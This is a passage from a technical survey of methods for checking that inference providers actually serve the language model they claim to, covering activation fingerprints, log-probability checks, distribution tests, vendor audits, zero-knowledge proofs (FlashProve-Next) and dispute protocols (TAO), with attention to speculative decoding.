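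| Qwen3-30B-A3B, A100 | 0.95 | 1.438 | 7.25 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, A100 | 0.9999 | 30 | 54 |

Activation-DiFR needed 43% to 80% fewer bytes than TOPLOC here. Running the model on a different GPU from the checker's had a larger effect, raising the number of bytes needed for the highest accuracy on Qwen3-30B-A3B from 0.375 to 30. TOPLOC's original design also applies one threshold to every model, and Karvonen and colleagues say this fails to detect small changes such as quantization. When they calibrated TOPLOC on honest runs, it also detected 4-bit weights from a few tokens.

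### What fingerprints don't test

A fingerprint shows that the claimed model processed the text, but not that the model chose its tokens. When Karvonen and colleagues changed the sampler's seed or raised the temperature to 1.1, the strict AUC of Activation-DiFR stayed at about 0.51, barely better than guessing. Speculation with the standard acceptance rule should therefore pass. The drafter influences which tokens the software picks, but the target model still processes them and the checker replays the same ones.

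A provider could do much worse and still pass the fingerprint check. It could let a small model write the whole text, then run the claimed model over it once to compute the fingerprints, which is in effect speculative decoding with every guess accepted. Prefill is so much faster than decode that the claimed model's share of the work would fall to between a fifth and a third. This weakens Karvonen and colleagues' argument that a cheater would have to do the computation they wanted to avoid.

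The faults described earlier would therefore fare differently. These predictions follow from how fingerprints work, and nobody seems to have measured them:

- MARS and other relaxed acceptance rules would pass, because the full target model scores the text that the provider returns.
- Drawing replacements from the wrong distribution would pass for the same reason.
- Skipping parts of the scoring pass would fail, because it changes the hidden states.
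- Misaligned batches would fail, because the model would combine tokens with the wrong cache entries.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a reasoning model trained with the help of untrusted computers around the world, pairs TOPLOC with other checks. Validators test the computation, the sampling and the plausibility of the data separately. They can audit batches at random, without announcing which ones they will check, and reward valid work and penalize invalid work. If each batch has a 10% chance of being audited, a cheater would get through 20 batches unnoticed only 12% of the time.

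### Fingerprints when the engine rejects guesses

With speculative decoding, a provider has to discard the hidden states that depend on rejected guesses before sending fingerprints. Suppose a scoring pass covers the last token of the text and four guesses, producing five vectors. If the software accepts two guesses and rejects the third, the vectors for the last token and the two accepted guesses belong to the final text. The engine discards the other two because they depend on the rejected guess.

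The round adds three tokens to the text, two accepted guesses and a replacement, and leaves three usable vectors. The next pass takes the replacement as input and produces its vector. A round with $a$ accepted guesses yields $a+1$ tokens and $a+1$ vectors, the same ratio as in plain decoding. The provider computes nothing extra, but it has to wait for the acceptance test before logging fingerprints and number them by their place in the text. If it logged all five vectors, later fingerprints would be two places off, and an honest provider would appear to be running the wrong model. Song's FlashProve-Next likewise gives rejected guesses no storage slots.

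The hidden states also contain rounding noise from wide passes and from the cache entries those passes wrote. This noise is probably tolerable, since a checker already has to allow for the noise of its own replay, which was larger in Khan and R's experiment. But the A100 results show how much noise can increase the amount of checking needed, so the calibration runs should include speculation with the provider's range of draft lengths. There seems to be no published test of TOPLOC or Activation-DiFR on speculative output, even from deployments of TOPLOC.

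### LOGIC: log probabilities as a fingerprint

*LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes a check from Inference.net, a company whose network lets any GPU owner serve requests. The check uses log probabilities, which most engines can already return. For every generated token, the provider sends the log probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, rounded to three decimals and compressed to about 25 to 31 bytes.

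The checker picks ten positions at random, recomputes their log probabilities and keeps the tokens that appear in both its own list and the provider's. It then compares the provider's pooled values with its own using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Honest providers running a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two kinds of GPU got p-values above 0.999. A provider using the 1-billion-parameter version got 0.006, and one using 8-bit weights got 0.15.

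LOGIC accepts a provider only if the p-value is at least 0.95. This threshold would reject 95% of honest providers if the two sets were independent samples. The threshold works because both sides compute nearly the same numbers for the same positions, but this makes the p-value a similarity score that no longer gives the false alarm rate. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the provider with 8-bit weights would have passed.

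Singh says that TOPLOC validates only the processing of the prompt, so it misses a provider who handles the prompt with the claimed model and generates with a cheaper one. Singh calls this a "speculative decoding attack", although it involves no drafts and no acceptance test. Karvonen and colleagues did use TOPLOC on generated tokens, so the limit isn't inherent to the method. LOGIC shares the weakness described above, because a cheating provider can run the claimed model over the finished text and send correct log probabilities for all of it.

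### Comparing many samples

Distribution tests need only text from the provider. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts many times to a provider and to a reference copy, then test whether the two sets of answers could come from the same distribution. Their statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_P')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q, y_Q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_Q)]$$

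Here $k$ measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt, $y_P$ and $y_P'$ are two answers from the reference, and $y_Q$ and $y_Q'$ are two from the provider. If the distributions differ, answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do, and the formula gives a positive value. Gao and colleagues got the best results when $k$ counted the positions at which two answers have the same token. With this choice, the formula for a single position reduces to the sum of the squared differences between the reference's and the provider's token probabilities.

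This test used 25 prompts, ten samples per prompt and 50 tokens per answer, or about 12,500 tokens from the provider. It detected quantization and watermarking with a median power of 77.4% at a 5% false-alarm rate. It had much less power to tell float16 from float32, which is acceptable if the checker considers that difference harmless. Comparing answers position by position can miss a fault that changes which tokens occur together but leaves each position's probabilities the same.

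In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models and found that the output distributions of 11 differed from those of Meta's published weights in both float32 and float16. Each test cost less than a dollar. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and their answers were less varied than the reference's. For one prompt, three of Perplexity's continuations gave the same publisher and year for a book, while the reference's continuations differed. A lower temperature or a relaxed acceptance rule could explain this, but the test can't identify the cause. Gao's co-author Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say that they shared no results with any provider before publication.

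*Model Equality Testing* requires repeated prompts, which a dishonest provider could spot and send to the correct model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt only once:

1. The checker gets one answer from the provider and generates 100 answers to the same prompt with the reference model.
2. It scores every answer by looking up each token's rank in the reference model's predictions (1 for the likeliest) and averaging the logarithms of the ranks.
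3. It finds where the provider's score falls among the 100 reference scores, as a fraction between 0 and 1, breaking ties at random.
4. It repeats this for 100 prompts. If the models are the same, the fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the checker tests whether they are.

With answers of 30 tokens, the provider generates at most 3,000 tokens and the checker 300,000. To measure the test's power, Zhu and colleagues replaced a growing share of the provider's answers, from none to all, with answers from an altered model and averaged the detection rate over these shares. The rank test scored 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit weights on three models, and MMD scored 0.21 to 0.63. For 8-bit weights, the rank test scored 0.049 on two of the models, no better than raising an alarm at random 5% of the time. Zhu and colleagues ran the MMD test on ten prompts instead of 25, so the comparison understates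 how well MMD could do with a larger budget.

Zhu and colleagues also tested real services. For Mistral-7B on Hugging Face, the MMD test found a difference every time and the rank test 19% of the time. The service had left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character. With the space restored, the MMD test found a difference 21% of the time. On a second type of GPU, the rank test found a difference in 6% to 9% of trials, close to its 5% target, so ordinary rounding differences barely affect it.

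*AgentProv* (2026) applies MMD to the tools a model calls. When the list of tools is short, the test can detect any difference in how often the model calls each one if the checker collects enough samples.

### Correct speculation passes, relaxed acceptance may not

The standard acceptance rule preserves the target model's distribution, so speculation should not change how often a provider passes a distribution test, apart from rounding effects. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues simulated speculation, so this expectation rests on the proof that the rule preserves the distribution and on the small effect of rounding in their results.

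Faulty or relaxed rules change the distribution. The table applies three statistics to the toy target and to earlier examples of such rules.

| Rule | Probabilities of A, B, C | Cross-entropy | Average log rank | MMD from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct speculation, any drafter | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.03 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Replacement drawn from $p$, Drafter 1 | 0.55, 0.33, 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.010 |
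| Replacement drawn from $p$, Drafter 2 | 0.4, 0.36, 0.24 | 1.10 | 0.51 | 0.015 |
| MARS as printed, Drafter 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.080 |

Relaxed acceptance can raise or lower cross-entropy, depending on the drafter. A relaxed rule that favours likely tokens lowers it, so the text looks better than honest text. Karvonen and colleagues flag only scores above the honest range, which is sensible for detecting quantization but would miss MARS. A checker looking for relaxed acceptance has to flag scores both above and below that range. Detecting the shortcut with Drafter 1, with a 5% risk each of a false alarm and a miss, would take about 400 tokens as uncertain as those in the toy example, or several thousand tokens of ordinary text.

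Cross-entropy also depends on the text. A correctly generated list of consecutive numbers scores much lower than a list of random ones. The checker could correct for this by subtracting the entropy of the model's distribution at each position, because the expected cross-entropy of correctly sampled tokens equals that entropy, whatever the text. Despite its flaws, cross-entropy detected the temperature change on Qwen3-30B-A3B that the average Token-DiFR score missed.

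If a speculative decoding engine derives its random numbers from the request's seed and the token's position, as Zeng and Zanette's does, two requests with the same prompt and seed return the same text. A checker who sends ten such requests gets the same sample ten times, and the MMD test would probably flag an honest provider. The checker should use a new seed for each request.

### Auditing five Llama services at temperature zero

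In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each 2,000 prompts at temperature zero and collected about 500,000 tokens per service. They replayed the text through a bfloat16 copy of the model and averaged the Token-DiFR scores, which at temperature zero are plain logit gaps. For comparison, they scored text from their own runs in four setups: bfloat16, 8-bit weights, an 8-bit cache and 4-bit weights.

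Groq scored between the bfloat16 run and the one with an 8-bit cache, consistent with the near-bfloat16 set-up it advertised. SiliconFlow scored close to the run with 8-bit weights, the format it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra scored higher, so their text differed more from the reference.

This method suits providers who use speculation, because a switched token adds only its own, usually tiny, margin to the average. Comparing whole texts would reject most honest speculative output. If a replay disagrees at eight positions in 1,000, as it did in Khan and R's experiment, and each disagreement adds a margin of one bfloat16 step, the average score is 0.001. By comparison, an 8-bit cache scored 0.01 to 0.02 in the sampled tests.

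The high scores of Cerebras and DeepInfra don't prove that they served a worse model. Both used an older chat template (the fixed text and markers that an engine puts around a user's message), which came with an older system prompt (standing instructions to the model). The checker replayed the answers with a different template, so its model was given a different prompt from the provider's. Karvonen and colleagues think this explains much of the gap, but they did not separate it from other causes. A checker could replay each text with every known template and keep the lowest score, but a high score could still come from quantization, a relaxed acceptance rule or something else.

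A greedy audit also covers only greedy requests. A provider could run the full model for requests at temperature zero and a cheaper one for all others. Gao and colleagues point out that even with an honest provider, greedy decoding checks only the most likely token at each position, while users often sample.

### Real faults: Anthropic and Kimi K2

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs that degraded answers from its Claude models in August and September 2025. None involved speculative decoding, but each tests these checks in a different way.

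In the first, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer prompts. The error affected 0.8% of that model's requests at the start and 16% in the worst hour. A checker who averaged over all traffic would have struggled to see it at first, because if the misrouted texts had scored 0.05, like text from 4-bit weights, the average would have risen by only 0.0004. Scoring each request separately would have helped, because later messages from the same user tended to go to the same wrong server.

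The second bug was a misconfiguration that gave high probability to tokens that should be very rare, such as Thai characters in answers to English questions. A replay would easily catch these tokens because each has a very large margin.

In the third, a fast approximate method for finding the likeliest tokens sometimes dropped the top one. This happens after the model has computed its hidden states, so a fingerprint of those states would still match. A replay would show the missing token as a large margin wherever the model had been confident. But the bug appeared or disappeared depending on the batch size and whether debugging tools were on, so the checker would have to replay texts from real traffic instead of sending special test prompts.

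Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which leaves the benchmark score almost unchanged. A replay scores the mistake itself, but only Anthropic could have run one, since it doesn't publish the weights.

Anyone could serve Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and many vendors did so badly. Moonshot explained in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that the model's performance varied between vendors and that customers had no easy way to check it. Moonshot's test covers tool calls, in which the model outputs a request for the surrounding software to run a search or some code. According to the documentation of EvalScope, an evaluation tool that includes the test, the test sends a fixed set of prompts to the vendor and measures how well the vendor's decisions to call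 a tool match those of Moonshot's own service. It scores the match with F1, which combines missed calls and unwanted ones, and also checks that each call has the required format.

Two honest services don't get an F1 score of 100% when their tool calls are compared, because the model samples its decisions. If it calls a tool 90% of the time on half of the prompts and 30% of the time on the rest, two independent runs would score about $(0.81 + 0.09)/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75$. In November 2025, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* set the threshold for the K2 Thinking model at 73%. Karvonen and colleagues mention vendors of Kimi K2 with scores of 61% to 72%, some of which are close to what an honest vendor might get. Correct speculative decoding wouldn't change the expected score, because it doesn't change the probability of a tool call.

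The number of calls can be more revealing. In the same test, Moonshot's service made 1,958 tool calls and Fireworks, another provider, made 1,703. Given the randomness that a 73% score implies, two honest runs would rarely differ by more than about 60 calls. Unless some requests failed, the two services were behaving differently, even though every Fireworks call had the right format.

Such gaps often have mundane causes. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with the later K2.6 model, traces many of the poor benchmark results that users reported to wrong decoding settings. Kimi's service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model is thinking. The developers also found widespread differences between their own service and other companies', and they built a set of six checks that takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. One check uses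 competition maths problems with very long answers, because short benchmarks can miss quantization and cache faults. Long answers should also expose speculation faults that grow with every round, as in BSP.

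## FlashProve-Next and TAO: proofs and disputes over a provider's computation

Replays, fingerprints and greedy audits all need a trusted copy of the model, and replaying sampled text also requires the full context and the seed. A customer of a closed model has none of these. The provider keeps the weights secret, often adds a hidden system prompt, and may hide pages of reasoning that the model writes before its answer.

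A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data, so a provider could use one to prove that its secret weights produced a given reply. Anthropic and several partners have built such a system, FlashProve. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that for a 1,024-token request to Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, the proof is about 19 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. It also reports that proving is about 72 times slower per GPU than serving the model in vLLM.

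Proof systems of this kind also compute with whole numbers. *Sable* (2026), which presents a similar system, describes how FlashProve replaces the model with an integer function. The provider's GPUs normally run a floating-point model, and its outputs can often differ from the integer function's. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), an integer stand-in had the same top token as the floating-point model at only 85% of 334,705 positions. A provider who served the floating-point model could not prove most of its honest replies.

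FlashProve-Next, by Song, an independent researcher, proves statements about the floating-point computation itself rather than an integer substitute for it. To save time, it proves only a random sample of that computation, as *Seal, Then Sample* does.

### How a provider proves a reply

1. The provider publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the weights, number formats, hidden prompts, sampling rule, secret sampling key and rounding limits. The string reveals none of them, but the provider can't later swap any of them without publishing a new one.
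2. The engine serves requests as usual. Small hooks record the inputs and outputs of every matrix multiplication and attention step.
3. After the reply, the provider condenses the recorded values into another short string, which seals the record.
4. A hash of the sealed record, the request and the visible reply determines which operations and which generated tokens to check. The provider can't know the sample before sealing the record.
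5. The provider produces a zero-knowledge proof that the sampled operations stayed within their rounding limits and the sampled tokens follow the sampling rule. Anyone can check it on an ordinary processor.

The commitment fixes which model the provider runs, but a provider who committed to an inferior model from the start would pass every check. Customers still have to trust that the published commitment matches the advertised model.

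### Rounding limits for each operation

In step 5, the proof recomputes each sampled operation from the inputs that the engine recorded and compares the result with the engine's output. The permitted difference depends on the numbers involved. A matrix multiplication consists of many sums of products, and for each sum the limit is

$$\left|\widehat{\langle a,b\rangle} - \langle a,b\rangle\right| \le \gamma_h \langle |a|,|b|\rangle + \eta$$

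The left side is the distance between the engine's sum and the exact one. On the right, $\langle |a|,|b|\rangle$ is the sum of the products' absolute values, $\gamma_h$ is a small factor that grows with the number of additions in a row, and $\eta$ allows for numbers too small for the format.

Suppose two of the products are 1,000 and −999 and the others are close to zero, so the exact sum is about 1. With partial sums in float32 and 128 additions in a row, $\gamma_h$ is about 0.0000076, which allows an error of up to 0.015. Storing the result in bfloat16 can add another 0.004. A fixed tolerance of 1% would reject some honest results here.

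Each check starts from recorded inputs, so rounding errors don't build up from one operation to the next. This suits speculative decoding, whose wide scoring passes leave rounding noise in the cache, as Khan and R found. FlashProve-Next takes the cached values as they are and checks whether the engine processed them correctly.

Song found that checking only the output of each layer was useless. Worst-case errors grow so fast inside a layer that the error limit for a typical layer of Qwen3-0.6B was about $10^{87}$ times the size of the change the layer makes. Checking every matrix multiplication worked, but it opened a loophole, because any matrix times zero is zero. A provider could skip every other layer and record zeros as the inputs to the missing operations. In a test, this saved 38% of the computation while only 0.011% counted as bad.

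Song closed the loophole by also counting an operation as bad if any of the few stages that feed it went wrong. The paper then gives two figures for the bad share in this test, 98.7% in a table and 38% in the text. Only the first is above the default threshold of one half.

The limits also hold only if the GPU kernels round as accurately as the provider has promised. With PyTorch's default settings, Nvidia's library kept partial sums in bfloat16 for long prompts, and 2,268 of 3,024 results from two kinds of matrix multiplication in Qwen3-0.6B exceeded the limit, by up to a factor of 31. An honest provider with the wrong setting would be unable to prove its replies. Keeping partial sums and logits in float32 solved the problem and slowed vLLM by 1% to 3%.

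### What the default thresholds allow

FlashProve-Next has two thresholds. The first, $\sigma$, caps the share of the computation, weighted by the compute used, that may fall outside the rounding limits. The second, $\rho$, caps the share of generated tokens that may break the sampling rule. Both are 0.5 by default.

Song acknowledges that the guarantee allows a provider to skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply. Song considers this acceptable because the usual ways to save money, such as sending a request to a smaller model or using coarser weights, affect nearly all of a reply's computation.

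The number of samples follows from the threshold. If half the tokens break the rule, a sample of $k$ tokens misses all of them with probability $0.5^k$. But a provider can change a random number in the sealed record and get a new sample, so Song allows for $2^{64}$ tries over the lifetime of the service. With 105 samples, the chance that any of these tries succeeds is at most

$$2^{64} \times 0.5^{105} = 2^{-41}$$

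or one in two trillion. The proof draws 105 samples from each of three pools: the computation on the prompt, the computation for the generated text, and the generated tokens. Without separate pools, a provider could hide a cheap model behind a long prompt. With 10,000 prompt tokens and 500 generated ones, generation is only about 5% of the computation.

Every sampled item has to pass, so a provider below the threshold would still fail most draws. The table applies the same formula to smaller shares of rule-breaking tokens.

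| Tokens that break the sampling rule | Chance that all 105 sampled tokens pass |
|---|---|
| 1% | 35% |
| 8% | 1 in 6,300 |
| 20% | 1 in 15 billion |
| 49% | 1 in $5 \times 10^{30}$ |

The second row is the worrying one, because a provider could write a reply with 4-bit weights, run the full model over it to get a valid record of the computation, and then redraw the sample until all 105 tokens in it passed. When Karvonen and colleagues replayed text from 4-bit weights with the right seed, 7% to 8% of the tokens differed from the full model's. Each redraw seems to need only a few hashes, so 6,300 of them would take almost no time.

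Lowering $\rho$ to 0.1 would stop this. The proof would then check 691 tokens, and a provider making $2^{64}$ tries would have about a two-in-a-million chance of succeeding at least once. FlashProve-Next also has a mode in which the customer or an auditor supplies a random seed after the provider has sealed the record. If that rules out retries, 51 token checks would catch the 4-bit text 98.6% of the time.

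### Drafts that nobody scored

Song lists accepting drafted tokens without scoring them among the shortcuts to catch. If the target model never processes those tokens, the provider has no valid record of the computation at those positions, and the computation checks should fail. If the target model processes them but the provider ignores its logits, the computation is sound, and only the sampling check can find the fault. Song's table of detection results includes neither case.

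The sampling rule determines which tokens are valid. It resembles Gumbel-Max, but a proof covering one random number per vocabulary token would take a lot of computation. Song instead divides the vocabulary into buckets of 32 tokens, picks a bucket by Gumbel-Max, and then picks a token inside it by inverse transform sampling.

The toy target gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A and B share one bucket and C is in another, so the buckets have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. With random numbers 0.5 and 0.3, their waiting times are 0.87 and 6.02, so the first bucket wins. A further random number of 0.7 gives $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$, which is past A's share of 0.5, so the token is B.

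The secret key and the position determine the random numbers, and the target model supplies the probabilities. The rule does not depend on the drafter, so, as with other drafter-invariant methods, a text that follows the rule throughout is the one the target model would have picked on its own, apart from near ties. If every token from a cheap model complies, that model has guessed the target's text correctly and the customer gets that text, so Song can treat the output as legitimate speculative sampling.

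Song adds that such a provider saves no computation, since the target model still has to process every token. The provider does save time, though, as it would with ordinary speculative decoding.

Rejected guesses don't count towards the pools. Otherwise a provider could compute 500 tokens badly, add 600 correctly computed guesses that it planned to reject, and lower the share of badly computed tokens to 45%.

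### Why the standard acceptance test fails the rule

Song allows only drafter-invariant sampling. Standard speculative sampling preserves the target model's distribution, but Song excludes it because the target's logits and the committed random numbers don't determine its output.

Even with the thresholds, an honest provider who uses the standard test would almost certainly fail. Its tokens would match the rule's picks about as often as samples drawn with a different seed, which matched 76% to 85% of the time in Karvonen and colleagues' runs. Even at 85%, all 105 tokens in a sample would pass only about once in 26 million draws. The provider's text is a proper sample from the right model, yet it breaks the rule two or three times as often as text from 4-bit weights.

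A broader rule could allow the standard test, but the provider would have to commit to the drafter as well, fix the draft lengths in advance and prove part of the drafter's computation. The rule would then once again determine each token, but changing the drafter would require a new commitment.

Buckets make drafting less effective. On synthetic logits that differed slightly between drafter and target, the two models chose the same token 87% of the time with buckets of 32 and 95% of the time with ordinary Gumbel-Max. With four guesses per round, the earlier formula gives 3.9 tokens per pass at 87% agreement and 4.5 at 95%. Song has not measured the acceptance rate with real models.

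Rounding leaves a dishonest provider some choice. The proof accepts any token that rounding could have produced, and a provider who knows the key can pick among these. Song bounds the chance that a token is available in this way by

$$(1+2\delta)\,\pi_u + \delta\,\pi_b$$

where $\pi_u$ is the token's probability, $\pi_b$ is its bucket's and $\delta$ measures the rounding. For a token with probability 1% in a bucket with 30%, the bound is about 6% if the logits are in bfloat16 ($\delta \approx 0.16$) and 1.08% in float32 ($\delta \approx 0.0025$). FlashProve-Next therefore requires float32 logits. Lower temperatures make $\delta$ larger in proportion.

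### False rejections, costs and machine-checked proofs

Song's tests produced no false rejections. In 392,928 checks on Qwen3-0.6B and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the largest error from honest computation was 99.4% of its limit. A second round covered five models, including the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 1.85 million checks of matrix multiplications and expert layers and 1.96 million of other operations. One failed check in the sample invalidates a proof, so even a failure rate of one in a million would matter on a busy service. A failure would also reveal something about the hidden values that caused it.

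Proving is slow, and the full proofs cover only small models.

| Model | Samples | Proof size | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, older method | 315 | 150 MB | 3,878 s | 12.0 s |
| Qwen3-0.6B, newer method | 153 | 8 MB | 570 s | 10.8 s |
| Qwen3-4B, newer method | 6 | 8 MB | 273 s | 7.2 s |

The first run used a weaker GPU than the other two. It proved a sequence of 152 tokens, only 10 of them in the visible answer, and took about 1,000 times as long as running the model. The second took about 100 times as long. To keep the overhead manageable, Song suggests proving about 1% of replies, chosen at random. The Qwen3-4B run used only six samples, two of them tokens, so a reply with half its tokens replaced would pass the token check one time in four. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Song proved only some matrix multiplications, without linking them to the reply.

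Recording the values also slows the server. On Qwen3-4B, the newer recording method reduced throughput by 1% to 13%, depending on batch size and prompt length.

Parts of the argument are written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. The 28 files contain no unproved steps. They cover the sample counts, how the chance of cheating adds up over many tries, and the claim that the sampling check always accepts an honest token if the rounding limits hold. They also contain a proof that coupled speculation returns the same tokens as picking them one at a time.

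That last proof assumes a fixed function from text to next token. On a real GPU the function varies slightly with pass width, so Song doesn't claim that the text is identical with and without speculation. Lean also doesn't check that real kernels obey the rounding limits, that the limits combine correctly within an operation, or that the proving software implements the mathematics.

### TAO: settling a dispute over one operation

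*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) avoids proofs for most requests by waiting for someone to object. The checker must be allowed to see the weights, so the method suits open models or checks by an authorised auditor.

The model's owner publishes hashes of the weights and of the list of operations, along with an error threshold for each operation. The provider runs the model, posts a hash of the input and output, and puts down a deposit. If nobody objects within a set period, the result stands. A challenger who recomputes it and finds too large a difference can open a dispute:

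1. The provider cuts the list of operations into consecutive parts and posts hashes of the values that enter and leave each part.
2. The challenger recomputes the parts and names the first one whose output is too far off.
3. They cut that part again, and continue until one operation is left. The challenger has accepted everything before it, so both sides agree on its inputs.

When each round split the computation into two parts, a dispute over Qwen3-8B took 13 rounds. To narrow the dispute to one operation, the challenger did between 0.46 and 1.00 times the computation of a normal forward pass.

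A bound on rounding error can settle the dispute with little computation. For a sum of 1,000 numbers, the strict worst-case bound is about 1,000 rounding units times the sum of their absolute values. Yao and colleagues assume that rounding errors are independent and partly cancel, which lowers the factor to about 126 with 99.9% confidence. If the provider's result lies outside this bound, the provider loses. Otherwise, a committee recomputes the operation, compares its difference from the provider's result with the published threshold, and votes. The vote is reliable only if a majority of the committee is honest.

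The team set the thresholds by running 50 inputs per model on four types of GPU, recording the largest differences for each operation and multiplying them by three. For the two language models tested, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds.

TAO tests whether a provider could cheat within the error limits by altering intermediate values so that the model chooses a different next token. On Qwen3-8B, the attack succeeded in up to 12.6% of attempts against the strict bound, up to 2.4% against the probabilistic bound, and never against the measured thresholds. None of 1,000 honest runs per model triggered a dispute. All tests used float32, and those on Qwen3-8B covered only a single next token. A rounding unit in bfloat16 is 65,536 times larger, so a provider using that format would need new thresholds.

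The deposit has to be large enough to make cheating unprofitable even if checks are rare. If honest computation costs 10 cents, a cheaper model costs 2 cents and checks catch 5% of cheats, the penalty has to exceed $8/0.05 = 160$ cents.

### Comparing traces of a speculative run

For longer texts, Yao and colleagues propose that the two sides first find the earliest generation step whose recorded state differs, then search within that step. They list several compatible optimisations but don't discuss speculative decoding or cache rollback. The difficulties below are inferences from how the protocol works.

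With speculative decoding, the provider and the challenger may divide the same output into different steps. A provider with four guesses per pass might generate 100 tokens in 30 passes, while a challenger who decodes without speculation needs 100. The provider's twentieth pass then covers tokens somewhere in the sixties, and each of its operations returns results for five positions where the challenger's returns one. TAO compares outputs number by number, so their shapes have to match.

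The provider could solve this by recording its guesses and how many it accepted in each pass. The challenger could then repeat the same wide passes without the drafter. Alternatively, the two sides could compare only the positions that ended up in the text. The thresholds would then have to allow for pass width as well as GPU type, because Khan and R found that one-token passes never matched wider ones bit for bit.

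Rolling back the cache causes the same problem here as with fingerprints. An engine may leave the cache entries for rejected guesses in memory until the next round overwrites them. If the provider hashes those entries as part of its state, a challenger who holds only the valid entries will get a different hash, and an honest provider will appear to have cheated. The recorded state should therefore include only the valid entries.

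An engine that fails to discard the cache entries of rejected guesses is harder to catch. It performs every matrix multiplication correctly but on the wrong inputs, so TAO's search could end without finding a faulty operation. TAO would have to treat the acceptance test and the rollback as separate operations that either side can recompute. FlashProve-Next avoids the problem by giving cache entries fixed addresses based on the final text. Rejected guesses have no address, so later operations have no valid way to read them.

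Near ties can also lead two honest parties to choose different tokens. Yao and colleagues suggest a fixed rule for them, such as choosing whichever token comes first in a set order. But the rule needs a cut-off for what counts as a near tie, and rounding can put the two parties' margins on opposite sides of it. With a cut-off of 0.1, a provider who sees a margin of 0.09 applies the rule, while a challenger who sees 0.11 takes the top token. The challenger could instead check the provider's recorded logits against the thresholds and, if they pass, test whether the claimed token follows from those logits.
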